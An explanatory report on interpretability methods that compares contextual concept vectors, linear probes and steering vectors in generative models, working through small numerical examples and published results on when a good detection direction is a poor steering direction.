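# Contextual concept vectors, steering vectors and probes: what each measures in a generative model and when to use it

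## What a model's activations are, and three questions to ask of them

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a human concept, such as positive sentiment, truthfulness or a style of painting, inside a neural network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, use these vectors to describe how a model's internal state shifts when a concept appears in the input, to detect the concept from the state alone, and to alter the state so that the output expresses more or less of the concept. They often use the same vector for all three purposes, but they disagree about whether they should.

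Between 2016 and 2019, many groups trained small classifiers on the internal states of language models to learn whether properties such as sentence length or grammatical category could be recovered from them (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Giulianelli and colleagues showed in 2018 that such a classifier could also be used to change a model's behaviour. Interest in control then grew fast. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 papers on it, most of them less than a year old at the time.

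### From input to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. The model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token, and each layer in turn changes the numbers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position while the model processes an input. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) and *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) both examine Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore produces 640 activations in this model, or about 2.6 million numbers.

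Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: in "The film was good, but not for children", it can carry information about "film" to the position of "good". In models that generate text, this traffic runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a small network with the name multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

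state after layer 5 = state after layer 4 + attention output of layer 5 + MLP output of layer 5

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers read from it and add to it, but it does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. (The equation omits the rescaling at each layer, a simplification that Barez and colleagues treat as harmless.) After the last layer, the model rescales the final state, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

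Because attention mixes in information from earlier words, the same word has different activations in different contexts. "Good" after "The film was" and "good" after "The film was not" start from the same vector and soon diverge. We also have no reason to expect a single number in an activation, such as the 17th, to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, which may involve all 4,096 numbers.

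In a diffusion model, which generates images, an activation has a denoising step as well as a layer and a position. As Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) describe, such a model starts from pure noise and produces a picture over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. At each step, the current noisy image passes through all the layers, and the network's output is used to make the image a little cleaner. The layers then run again on the cleaner image. A vector for "watercolour" from an early step may therefore not suit a late one. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) reports that in several text-to-image models, some phases of the process favour some concepts over others, even when the concepts are of the same type.

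### Adding, projecting and comparing

Three vector operations recur throughout this field, and vectors with two numbers each are enough to show them. Suppose an activation is (5, 0) and the direction for positive sentiment is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

Addition works entry by entry. Adding the sentiment direction twice gives (5, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (6.2, 1.6).

Projection measures how far an activation extends along a direction. For a direction of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and summing the results. The original activation has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. After the addition, the projection is 6.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 5. The projection rose by 2 because the added vector has length 2 along this direction, and the same would happen with any direction, including a meaningless one. A higher projection at the layer where a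 vector was added is therefore not evidence that the model's output will change.

Cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, here 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The activation (10, 0) has twice the projection of (5, 0) on the sentiment direction, but the same cosine.

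Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is close to zero. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, gives ±0.017 as the typical cosine between unrelated directions, so even a cosine of 0.1 is about six times the typical size. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) notes that activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so two of them may have a high cosine merely because all activations share a component. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes vectors for 500 concepts in the model Gemma3-27B, each computed by subtracting the average activation for 100 unrelated words. The cosines between these concept vectors average 0.03, but their standard deviation is 0.28, roughly twenty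 times what random directions in the same number of dimensions would give. Many pairs of concepts evidently overlap or oppose each other far more than they would by chance.

These operations matter because most work with concept vectors assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds for sentiment, projecting an activation onto one fixed direction measures approximately how positive the text is, and adding that direction to the activation makes the output more positive. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts.

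### Three questions about sentiment

Take positive sentiment as the concept and short film reviews as the text.

To find out how positive sentiment in the input changes the internal state, a researcher varies the sentiment and keeps everything else fixed. "The film was wonderful" and "The film was dreadful" are a matched pair, meaning that they share a context and differ only in whether the concept is present. Subtracting the second activation from the first, at the same layer and position, gives the contextual displacement for that pair. A single displacement depends a good deal on the two particular words, so the researcher averages displacements over many contexts to get the contextual concept vector. This evidence is experimental because each displacement is the effect of a change the researcher made.

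Exactly what changed remains uncertain. Contrasting "wonderful" with "dreadful" may give a different vector from contrasting it with "long". Scherbakov and colleagues make this point about concepts in general, and they define a direction by a concept together with its opposite. The problem is worse with photographs, because removing a dog's snout from a picture means putting something else in its place, and *What is Missing?* (2026) observes that the replacement may introduce new concepts.

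Can sentiment be read from the activations? A researcher can test this with a probe, a classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict from activations whether a concept is present. The researcher collects reviews with known labels, records the model's activations on them, trains the probe on some of the reviews and tests it on the rest. The researcher changes neither the input nor the activations, and the evidence is a correlation. If the positive reviews also happen to be longer, the probe may have learned to detect length. Even if the probe does track sentiment, the later layers may not use the information it found, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

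How does the output change if the activations are changed? To find out, a researcher adds a steering vector to the activations during generation and compares the text with what the model writes from the same prompt without it. Scherbakov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a short social-media post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. Without steering, the model wrote that hard work and opportunity make change possible. With a vector for helplessness added at layer 14, it wrote that people are often stuck where they are. Because the researchers changed only the activation, that change caused the difference in the text. The experiment does not show that ordinary gloomy writing produces the same change inside the model, or that the vector affected only the intended concept.

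An experiment on images shows why a good answer to the second question does not settle the third. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-Next, a model that takes pictures as well as text. Linear probes on its residual stream recovered the category of a photograph about as well as classifiers on top of dedicated image models. To test whether LLaVA-Next uses those directions, the researchers also steered it. When they steered the model's activations on a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", it described a picnic, still outdoors. Vectors derived from the words for the same categories steered no better than random ones.

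The linear representation hypothesis divides in much the same way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes three versions: one about pairs, whose differences should all lie in a shared subspace; one about measurement with a linear probe; and one about intervention with a steering vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims rather than a single one, and that different stages of an analysis can rely on different claims without anyone noticing. For example, a researcher might show that a probe can measure sentiment and then write as though they had shown that the model depends on it.

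### One object under several names

The field's vocabulary makes such confusions easy. Many of them concern the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. Gangloff calls it a concept vector, and also a "reading vector", to distinguish it from the "writing vector" that most strongly makes a model write the concept's name. Scherbakov and colleagues prefer "feature vector", although their subtitle uses "concept vectors". *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) calls an activation minus a baseline a "concept direction". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has a heading "Concept Vector Extraction", but the first sentence below it that gives a formula refers to "a steering vector". *EasySteer* (2025), a paper on a software package for steering, calls the mean difference a "concept vector" and then steers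 with it.

These vectors are the same kind of object, but they can differ in detail because authors subtract different things. Scherbakov and colleagues subtract the average for the opposite concept, Gangloff subtracts the average over all the concepts in the collection, and others subtract the average for a list of unrelated words.

Papers also use the name "concept vector" for different things. In *NEAT* (2025) it is a plain average of activations, with nothing subtracted, so a vector for positive film reviews would also contain whatever all English film reviews have in common. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an early and influential paper on image classifiers, introduced the "concept activation vector", which is the direction perpendicular to a linear classifier's dividing plane and therefore a probe direction. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson,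 2026) builds its concept vectors from attention outputs and contrasts them with "function vectors", which drive a model's performance on a task. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) uses the term for three constructions, including the mean difference.

Researchers often name a vector after what they plan to do with it. Calling a mean difference a "steering vector" before anyone has steered with it assumes an answer to the third question. It is safer to use "mean difference" for the arithmetic, "probe" for something that detects a concept, and "steering vector" for a vector that changes the output.

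"Contextual concept vector" has no settled definition in the research literature. This report's working definition is the contextual displacement averaged over many contexts, interpreted as the concept's effect on the model's internal state. The closest published usage is in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models acquire grammar during training. It pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and calls the difference between their activations a "grammatical concept vector". It averages these differences into a single vector, but also measures how many independent directions the individual differences spread over.

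## How the three tools are built from the same data

A researcher can build all three tools from one set of matched pairs. Suppose they write a positive and a negative film review for each context, then record the activation at the last token of each review, always at the same layer. In this example, each activation has only two numbers, x and y, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Context | Positive | Negative | Displacement |
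|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was …" | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| "The acting, on the whole, was …" | (6, 3) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| "My sister found the ending …" | (0, −2) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

### The average displacement

The last column holds the contextual displacements. For a concept c and a context K,

d(c, K) = h(K with c) − h(K without c)

where h is the activation. *What is Missing?* describes the same comparison for image classifiers in causal terms: the researcher sets a concept to present or absent in an otherwise fixed input, and the resulting change in a neuron's activation is the concept's effect. That effect can be negative. A classifier may, for instance, recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout. A displacement of −1 is therefore as much an effect of the concept as a displacement of +1.

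Averaging the three displacements gives (2, 0), which is the contextual concept vector for positive sentiment in this small data set. Averaging discards some variation, so *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) treats a single vector per concept as a useful approximation.

There is another way to reach the same result. The average positive activation is (3, 0.67) and the average negative activation is (1, 0.67), so the mean difference is also (2, 0). This is no coincidence, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages:

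(1/n) Σ [h(Kᵢ with c) − h(Kᵢ without c)] = (1/n) Σ h(Kᵢ with c) − (1/n) Σ h(Kᵢ without c)

The equation holds for any pairing of the same texts. If the researcher moved each negative review up one row and the top one to the bottom, the displacements would become (0, −1), (7, 4) and (−1, −3), and their average would still be (2, 0). Matching is still useful for two reasons. First, an individual displacement isolates the effect of sentiment only if the two reviews share a context. The displacement (7, 4) mixes that effect with the effect of swapping one sentence for another. Second, matching ensures that both averages cover the same contexts, so whatever the contexts contribute cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

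Scherbakov and colleagues used a language model to write matched pairs of stories. For each concept and its opposite, the model wrote a shared setup and then two stories based on it, one for each. In some versions, the researchers put a description naming both the concept and its opposite before each story. Because the description was the same for both stories, it had almost no influence on the resulting vector.

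### Pairs that do not match

Suppose the positive reviews are on average ten words longer than the negative ones, and ten extra words add (1, 1) to the activation. The mean difference is then (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), so part of the "sentiment" vector represents length. Collecting more reviews of the same kind does not remove the length component, because a larger data set averages out only random differences between the two groups, not consistent ones.

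*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The truth of these statements has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the model LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them, so the true ones tend to be more probable as text. A mean difference computed from these statements could therefore be a direction for probable text rather than truth.

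Marks and Tegmark also wrote versions with "not", which reverse the relationship between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Across these negated statements, the correlation drops to −0.63. Pooling the two sets cancels much of the confound but preserves the truth signal. As a check, the paper also includes non-factual texts that end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. A direction that separates these texts tracks probability at least in part.

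### The probe

A linear probe converts an activation into a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with as many numbers as the activation, and b is a constant that sets the threshold between "positive" and "negative". The researcher labels each review 1 or 0, then usually fits w and b with logistic regression, which converts scores into probabilities and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. This method doesn't use information about how the reviews are paired.

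Another method, contrast-consistent search, uses the pairs and ignores the labels. It looks for a w that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one and stay away from 0.5 (Schouten and Bloem, 2025, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*).

It makes sense to hold out whole pairs for the test, so that the contexts are new as well as the reviews. The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the direction of w, because changing b or making w longer doesn't change the order of the scores.

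A researcher can also skip the fitting and use the mean difference as w. Detecting a concept this way takes little text, but measuring how the concept moves the activation takes far more. With only 8 stories on each side, the vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues reached median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 on held-out stories, depending on the model, but their directions were not yet stable. Two vectors for the same concept, built from separate sets of 8, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

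### The steering vector

Written as a formula, steering is simple addition:

h′ = h + a·v

The vector v sets the direction of the push and the number a sets its strength. Activations differ greatly in length between models, so the same a can be a large push in one model and a negligible one in another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives typical lengths of about 10 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 for Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 for Gemma-3-12B at the layers studied. The paper therefore scales v to length 1 and multiplies the push by the length of the activation, so that a = 0.1 always means a push one tenth as long as the activation.

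To measure the effect on sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker cut each review off after 24 words, append "Overall, the experience was" and measure how much steering shifts the odds of a positive next word against a negative one. They also measure steering's side effect, the change it causes in the model's predictions on unrelated text. Without that check, a vector could look effective merely because it disturbs the model more.

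There are several common ways to obtain v.

- **A single pair.** The first row of the table gives (2, 0) and the second gives (3, 1). This method, known as activation addition, takes almost no work, but the vector inherits every peculiarity of the two texts.
- **The mean difference.** Here it is (2, 0). This is the steering vector of contrastive activation addition, up to a scale factor.
- **The first principal component of the displacements.** A principal component is a direction along which data vary most. The standard procedure subtracts the average first, which would be a mistake here. Removing (2, 0) from each displacement leaves (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their first component lies along (1, 1). That is how the contexts differ from each other, not what they have in common. Without the subtraction, the component is about (0.99, 0.16), within ten degrees of the mean difference.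 A principal component also has no sign, so the researcher has to check which end is positive.
- **Training by gradient descent.** The researcher keeps the model's weights fixed, adds some starting vector and measures how probable the desired outputs are. Calculus shows how a small change to each number in v would affect that probability. The researcher adjusts v accordingly and repeats the procedure many times. This requires examples of the desired output, but no matched pairs.

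Gradient descent optimises a steering vector directly for its effect on the model's output, but the procedure doesn't require the vector to match how positive text changes the activations.

### The same numbers, different claims

The same array, (2, 0), has now served as a contextual concept vector, a probe direction and a steering vector, but the researcher makes a different claim in each case.

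Someone who calls the vector a contextual concept vector claims that positive sentiment in the input moves the activation by (2, 0) on average. One can test this by writing new matched pairs in new contexts and checking whether the average displacement is still close to (2, 0). For pairs that differ in something else, such as length, the average displacement should be close to zero. Someone who uses the vector as a probe claims that positive reviews will score higher than negative ones, and the held-out AUROC tests that. Someone who uses it as a steering vector claims that adding it will make the output more positive, and only a steering experiment can test that.

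### When the best probe is a useless steering vector

Suppose the researcher collects many more reviews and the mean difference is still (2, 0). Reviews with the same sentiment also vary among themselves. The within-class covariance matrix describes this variation:

Σ = [[4, 2], [2, 2]]

The diagonal gives the variance of x, which is 4, and of y, which is 2. The 2 in the other two places means that x and y tend to rise and fall together. The following recipe would produce exactly this matrix:

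x = sentiment + z + e

y = z

Sentiment is 2 in positive reviews and 0 in negative ones. The shared noise z, which might come from the topic of the film, has variance 2 and enters both numbers. The private noise e also has variance 2 but enters only x. All the noise follows a normal distribution, and z and e are independent of each other and of sentiment.

Positive sentiment never moves y, so it seems natural to ignore y when detecting sentiment. The best linear probe does not. For normal distributions with equal covariance, the highest possible AUROC comes from the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

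w = Σ⁻¹ × (2, 0) = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]] × (2, 0) = (1, −1)

The probe's score is therefore x − y, which gives y as much weight as x. Although y carries no information about sentiment, subtracting it from x removes the shared noise and leaves sentiment + e. For example, if a negative review has z = 2, a positive one has z = −1, and e is 0 in both, their activations are (2, 2) and (1, −1). Using x alone would make the negative review look more positive, 2 against 1. The probe scores them 0 and 2, which is the right order.

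To find the AUROC, compare a random positive review with a random negative one. On either direction, (1, 0) or (1, −1), the positive score is higher by 2 on average. The variance of x is 4, but the variance of x − y is only 4 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 2. The gap between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score, so its standard deviation is √8 ≈ 2.83 for the mean difference and √4 = 2 for the probe. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the gap is above zero is:

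- along the mean difference: Φ(2 / 2.83) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76
- along the probe: Φ(2 / 2) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84

The effect of steering depends on how the rest of the model uses x and y, which can't be learned from the reviews. Suppose the output becomes more positive in proportion to x + y. A push of length 1 along the mean difference adds (1, 0) and changes the output by 1. A push of length 1 along the probe adds (0.71, −0.71), which raises x and lowers y by the same amount, so the output does not change. The strongest push of length 1 is along (1, 1). It adds (0.71, 0.71) and changes the output by 1.41. Gradient descent on a vector of fixed length would find this direction.

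Some directions lie between the probe and the mean difference. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so researchers usually regularise it by adding a constant λ to every entry on the diagonal. A small λ gives a direction near the Fisher discriminant if the original matrix has an inverse, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker use this family of directions to move gradually between the two. In the example, setting λ to the average variance, 3, gives a direction along (5, −2).

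| Direction | AUROC | Output change for a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), Fisher discriminant | 0.84 | 0 |
| (5, −2), regularised with λ = 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| (1, 0), mean difference | 0.76 | 1 |
| (1, 1), gradient descent | 0.67 | 1.41 |

In this example, directions that detect sentiment better are worse at steering, but only because of the assumption about the output. If the output followed x − y instead, the probe would be the best steering vector, with a change of 1.41, and (1, 1) would do nothing. The activations and labels would be the same either way, so finding the best steering direction requires testing how the output changes. In the three language models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best probe was not the best steering direction.

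Adding the mean difference, (2, 0), to the activation of a negative review produces exactly the activation of a positive review with the same z and e. A push along (1, 1) affects the output more, but it also changes y, which sentiment does not affect, so the resulting activation is less like any that a positive review would produce.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met the same problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two measurement channels. One picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1). A surgeon who read those weights as a map of the brain signal might conclude that it is present in both places and operate in the wrong one.

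Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the data and suppresses everything else. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In the film reviews, the probe (1, −1) is the filter and the mean difference (2, 0) is the pattern. The size of a channel's weight in the filter doesn't show how strongly the signal appears in that channel. In another of their examples, a channel with no information about the two classes gets twice the weight of the channel that has all of it.

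Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it back into a pattern:

Σw = [[4, 2], [2, 2]] × (1, −1) = (4 − 2, 2 − 2) = (2, 0)

This multiplication undoes the inverse in the Fisher discriminant, and the entries of the product are the covariances of x and y with the probe's score. The covariance for y is zero, despite its weight of −1, because y consists only of z and the score no longer contains z. Haufe and colleagues use the total covariance, which also includes the variation between positive and negative reviews. With equal numbers of both, that matrix is [[5, 2], [2, 2]] and the product is (3, 0), which is longer but points in the same direction.

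In their simulation with 64 channels and 100 data sets, the weights of an unregularised linear classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. After multiplication by the covariance, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for the classifiers they tested. This conversion is exact for the Fisher discriminant, but not for regularised probes. Multiplying (5, −2) by the total covariance gives (21, 6), which is 16 degrees away from the mean difference. A researcher who has the labels can compute the mean difference directly.

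Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the distinction in image classifiers. They pasted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions and measured how this displaced the network's activations. At every convolutional layer they examined, the mean difference had a higher cosine with these displacements than the weights of a linear classifier did. As expected, the weights were better at separating images with a timestamp from images without one.

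For language models, Schouten and Bloem derive both directions from pairs of statements. The difference between the two activations in a pair shows how to get from one side to the other. Their sum, once each side is centred on zero, shows what the pair has in common, which should not affect a good probe's score. In the film reviews, if we leave out the private noise e, these sums all lie along (1, 1), so the probe (1, −1), which is perpendicular to them, gives each a score of zero.

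A filter works only if the noise behaves as it did in the training data. Suppose x and y have the same variances in a new set of reviews but are no longer correlated. Subtracting y then adds noise instead of removing it, so the variance of x − y rises to 6 and the probe's AUROC drops to 0.72, while the mean difference's AUROC stays at 0.76. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and use the plain mean difference otherwise.

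Without regularisation, a direction in which the activations barely vary can also receive an enormous weight, because multiplying by the inverse covariance divides by that tiny variance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a test in which a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for more than nine tenths of an unregularised probe.

However, the covariance correction cannot fix badly matched data. If the positive reviews are longer, the mean difference is (3, 1) whether the researcher computes it directly or recovers it from the Fisher discriminant. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for brain signals that occur together, because researchers cannot tell from the recordings whether two processes are naturally linked or the experiment happened to trigger both at once. For film reviews, the remedy is to make the two reviews in each pair the same length.

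## The case for using one direction for all three jobs

The argument for a single vector starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a model stores positive sentiment along a direction u of length 1, so that an activation is

h = r + s·u

where s is the sentiment of the text and r is everything else in the activation. Two reviews that share r and differ in s then have a displacement along u. Projecting an activation onto u gives s, plus whatever part of r lies along u. Adding a·u gives r + (s + a)·u, which is the activation that a more positive review with the same r would have produced. At that position, the later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so steering with u should work like more positive text.

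Detection along u works best if r adds only noise that has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. The covariance matrix is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so the Fisher discriminant points along the mean difference. In the film-review example, the topic of the film moved both numbers together, so the best probe differed from the mean difference. Real models needn't meet the noise condition exactly, because u can be a good detector without being the best one.

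A vector is also more credible if it passes several tests. A vector that tracks only the length of reviews might detect sentiment in a data set where positive and negative reviews differ in length, but adding it to the activations would be unlikely to make the output more positive. If a vector detects sentiment in new text and also changes the sentiment of the output, a confound such as length is a less likely explanation.

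### Early uses of a shared vector

The practice is older than steering large language models. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* starts with pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations inside an image-recognition network, and its weights become the concept activation vector. The paper then uses the same vector to calculate whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise or fall if the activation for a zebra picture moved a tiny step along the vector. This calculation is the dot product of the vector with the gradient of the zebra score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

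The probe direction thus also serves as the direction of a push, although the push is infinitesimal and only the sign of its effect counts. Any set of pictures yields some vector, so the method retrains the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. It keeps the concept only if the resulting shares differ significantly from one half. The paper also checks the method against a known answer, using networks trained to classify pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong. Removing the captions showed how much each network relied on the image, and the concept scores closely matched this.

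Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought the idea to large language models and gave the field its name, dividing it into reading and control. For reading, they show the model a text, ask it to consider the amount of a concept in that text, and record its activations. They then get a "reading vector" from a linear model, often the first principal component of differences between activations. For control, they change the activations to make the model more honest, for example. Their honesty methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary accuracy. However, they used several control methods, so this gain doesn't establish how well the reading vector steers. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) described the shared vector as a standard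 recipe, in which researchers find a direction with a probe or principal component analysis and then adjust the activation along it.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how a direction for reading relates to a direction for steering. They consider only the end of the network, where the mathematics is simple. A context such as "Long live the" has by then become a vector λ, and every token in the vocabulary has an output vector γ. The model scores each token by λ·γ and converts the scores into probabilities. The log odds of one token against another are therefore the difference between their scores:

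log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The output vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" is a linear probe, because its dot product with any context vector gives the log odds that the next word is "queen" rather than "king". The two words are a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ only in the concept of interest, here gender. If the differences for "woman" and "man" and for "actress" and "actor" point the same way, their common direction is a probe for gender. Unlike a probe trained on text, it can't learn accidental correlations, such as treating French as a sign of maleness because most of the French texts in the training data were about men.

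A steering direction comes from the difference between the vectors for two contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," which is called a contextual displacement. Park, Choe and Veitch accept it as a direction for gender only if it changes gender without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as capitalisation. Its dot product with the gender probe must therefore be positive, and its dot product with the capitalisation probe must be zero.

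For example, if the gender probe is (1, 0) and the capitalisation probe is (1, 1), the steering vector for gender has to be perpendicular to (1, 1), so it lies along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to a context raises its gender score by 1 and leaves its capitalisation score unchanged. Adding the gender probe itself would raise both scores by 1, so the model would shift towards capitalised words as well as female ones.

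An inner product generalises the dot product by placing a matrix M between the two vectors:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb

Park, Choe and Veitch call an inner product causal if it is zero for the probes of any two concepts that can vary independently. In the example, the ordinary dot product of the two probes is 1, but their inner product under M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] is 0, so M defines a causal inner product. M also turns each probe into the matching steering vector; for example, M × (1, 0) = (1, −1). They prove that the matrix of any causal inner product does this if there are enough independent concepts to span the space.

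A change of coordinates can also make the probe and the steering vector identical. It replaces every activation (x, y) with (x, x + y), and every probe or output vector (x, y) with (x − y, y). An activation of (3, 2) becomes (3, 5), and the capitalisation probe becomes (0, 1). The score was 3 + 2 = 5 before the change and is still 5 after it.

| Vector | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
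| Gender probe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gender steering vector | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Capitalisation probe | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Capitalisation steering vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point for full-size models. An invertible change of this kind leaves every token's probability unchanged, so the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

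The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) correctly credits the causal inner product with unifying the geometry of probing and steering, but that doesn't justify adding a probe's weights to an activation. In the coordinates the model's software uses, gender needs two arrays of numbers, (1, 0) for detection and (1, −1) for steering. Whether they count as one direction depends on which representations are treated as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by that choice.

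### Testing the theory on real models

For a real model, Park, Choe and Veitch estimate M from the vocabulary. They assume that learning that a random word is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows down M without fixing it completely, and they choose the simplest option, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors:

steering vector = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × probe

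The formula resembles the Fisher discriminant, which uses the covariance of activations to turn a mean difference into a probe. This formula instead uses the covariance of output vectors to turn a probe into a steering vector.

The experiments used LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, including verb tense, gender and pairs of languages, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each. For nearly all the concepts, a held-out word pair aligned better with the direction computed from the other pairs than random word pairs did. The clearest exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". A French-to-Spanish direction built only from word pairs also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction did not. When the researchers steered "Long live the" towards female, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually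 dropped out of the top five. The same vector made "woman" the most likely next word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

Steering towards female also left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Adding a vector at the final layer changes the log odds between two words by its dot product with the difference between their output vectors, whatever the context, so the result follows from the near-zero inner product of the two concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that such orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, including where it should not.

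How much the probe and the steering vector differ depends on the model. They would be the same if M were the identity matrix. In LLaMA-2, most independent concepts were already nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, although the causal inner product did better. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to capture the relations between concepts, so adding a probe directly is riskier in that model.

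The theory also covers few of the concepts that people want to steer. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue, so truthfulness has no suitable word pairs. Even "king" and "queen" are ambiguous, since they are also neighbouring playing cards. They return to displacements between contrasting prompts, which can be computed at any layer. They rescale the displacements to the same length before adding them, so that a few very long ones don't dominate. They measure length either in the ordinary way or with the covariance of the output vectors. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the original theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

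In a later paper, the theory's three originators and a new co-author reject the direct addition of probes. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call it a "type mismatch", because a probe is something that acts on activations and not itself an activation. They also criticise the focus on log odds. Even if the odds of "King" against "king" stay the same, both words can lose probability to unrelated ones. Their alternative, dual steering, moves the activation in small steps Δλ that satisfy

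Cov(γ | λ) × Δλ = ε × probe

where ε is a small number. The covariance now gives each token a weight equal to its current probability, while the earlier formula treated all tokens alike. The array to add therefore changes with the context and after every step.

In one of their tests, they tried to move Gemma-3-4B's next verb into the third person after a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe eventually did this, but in the process it shifted a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across their experiments, dual steering disturbed unrelated predictions less.

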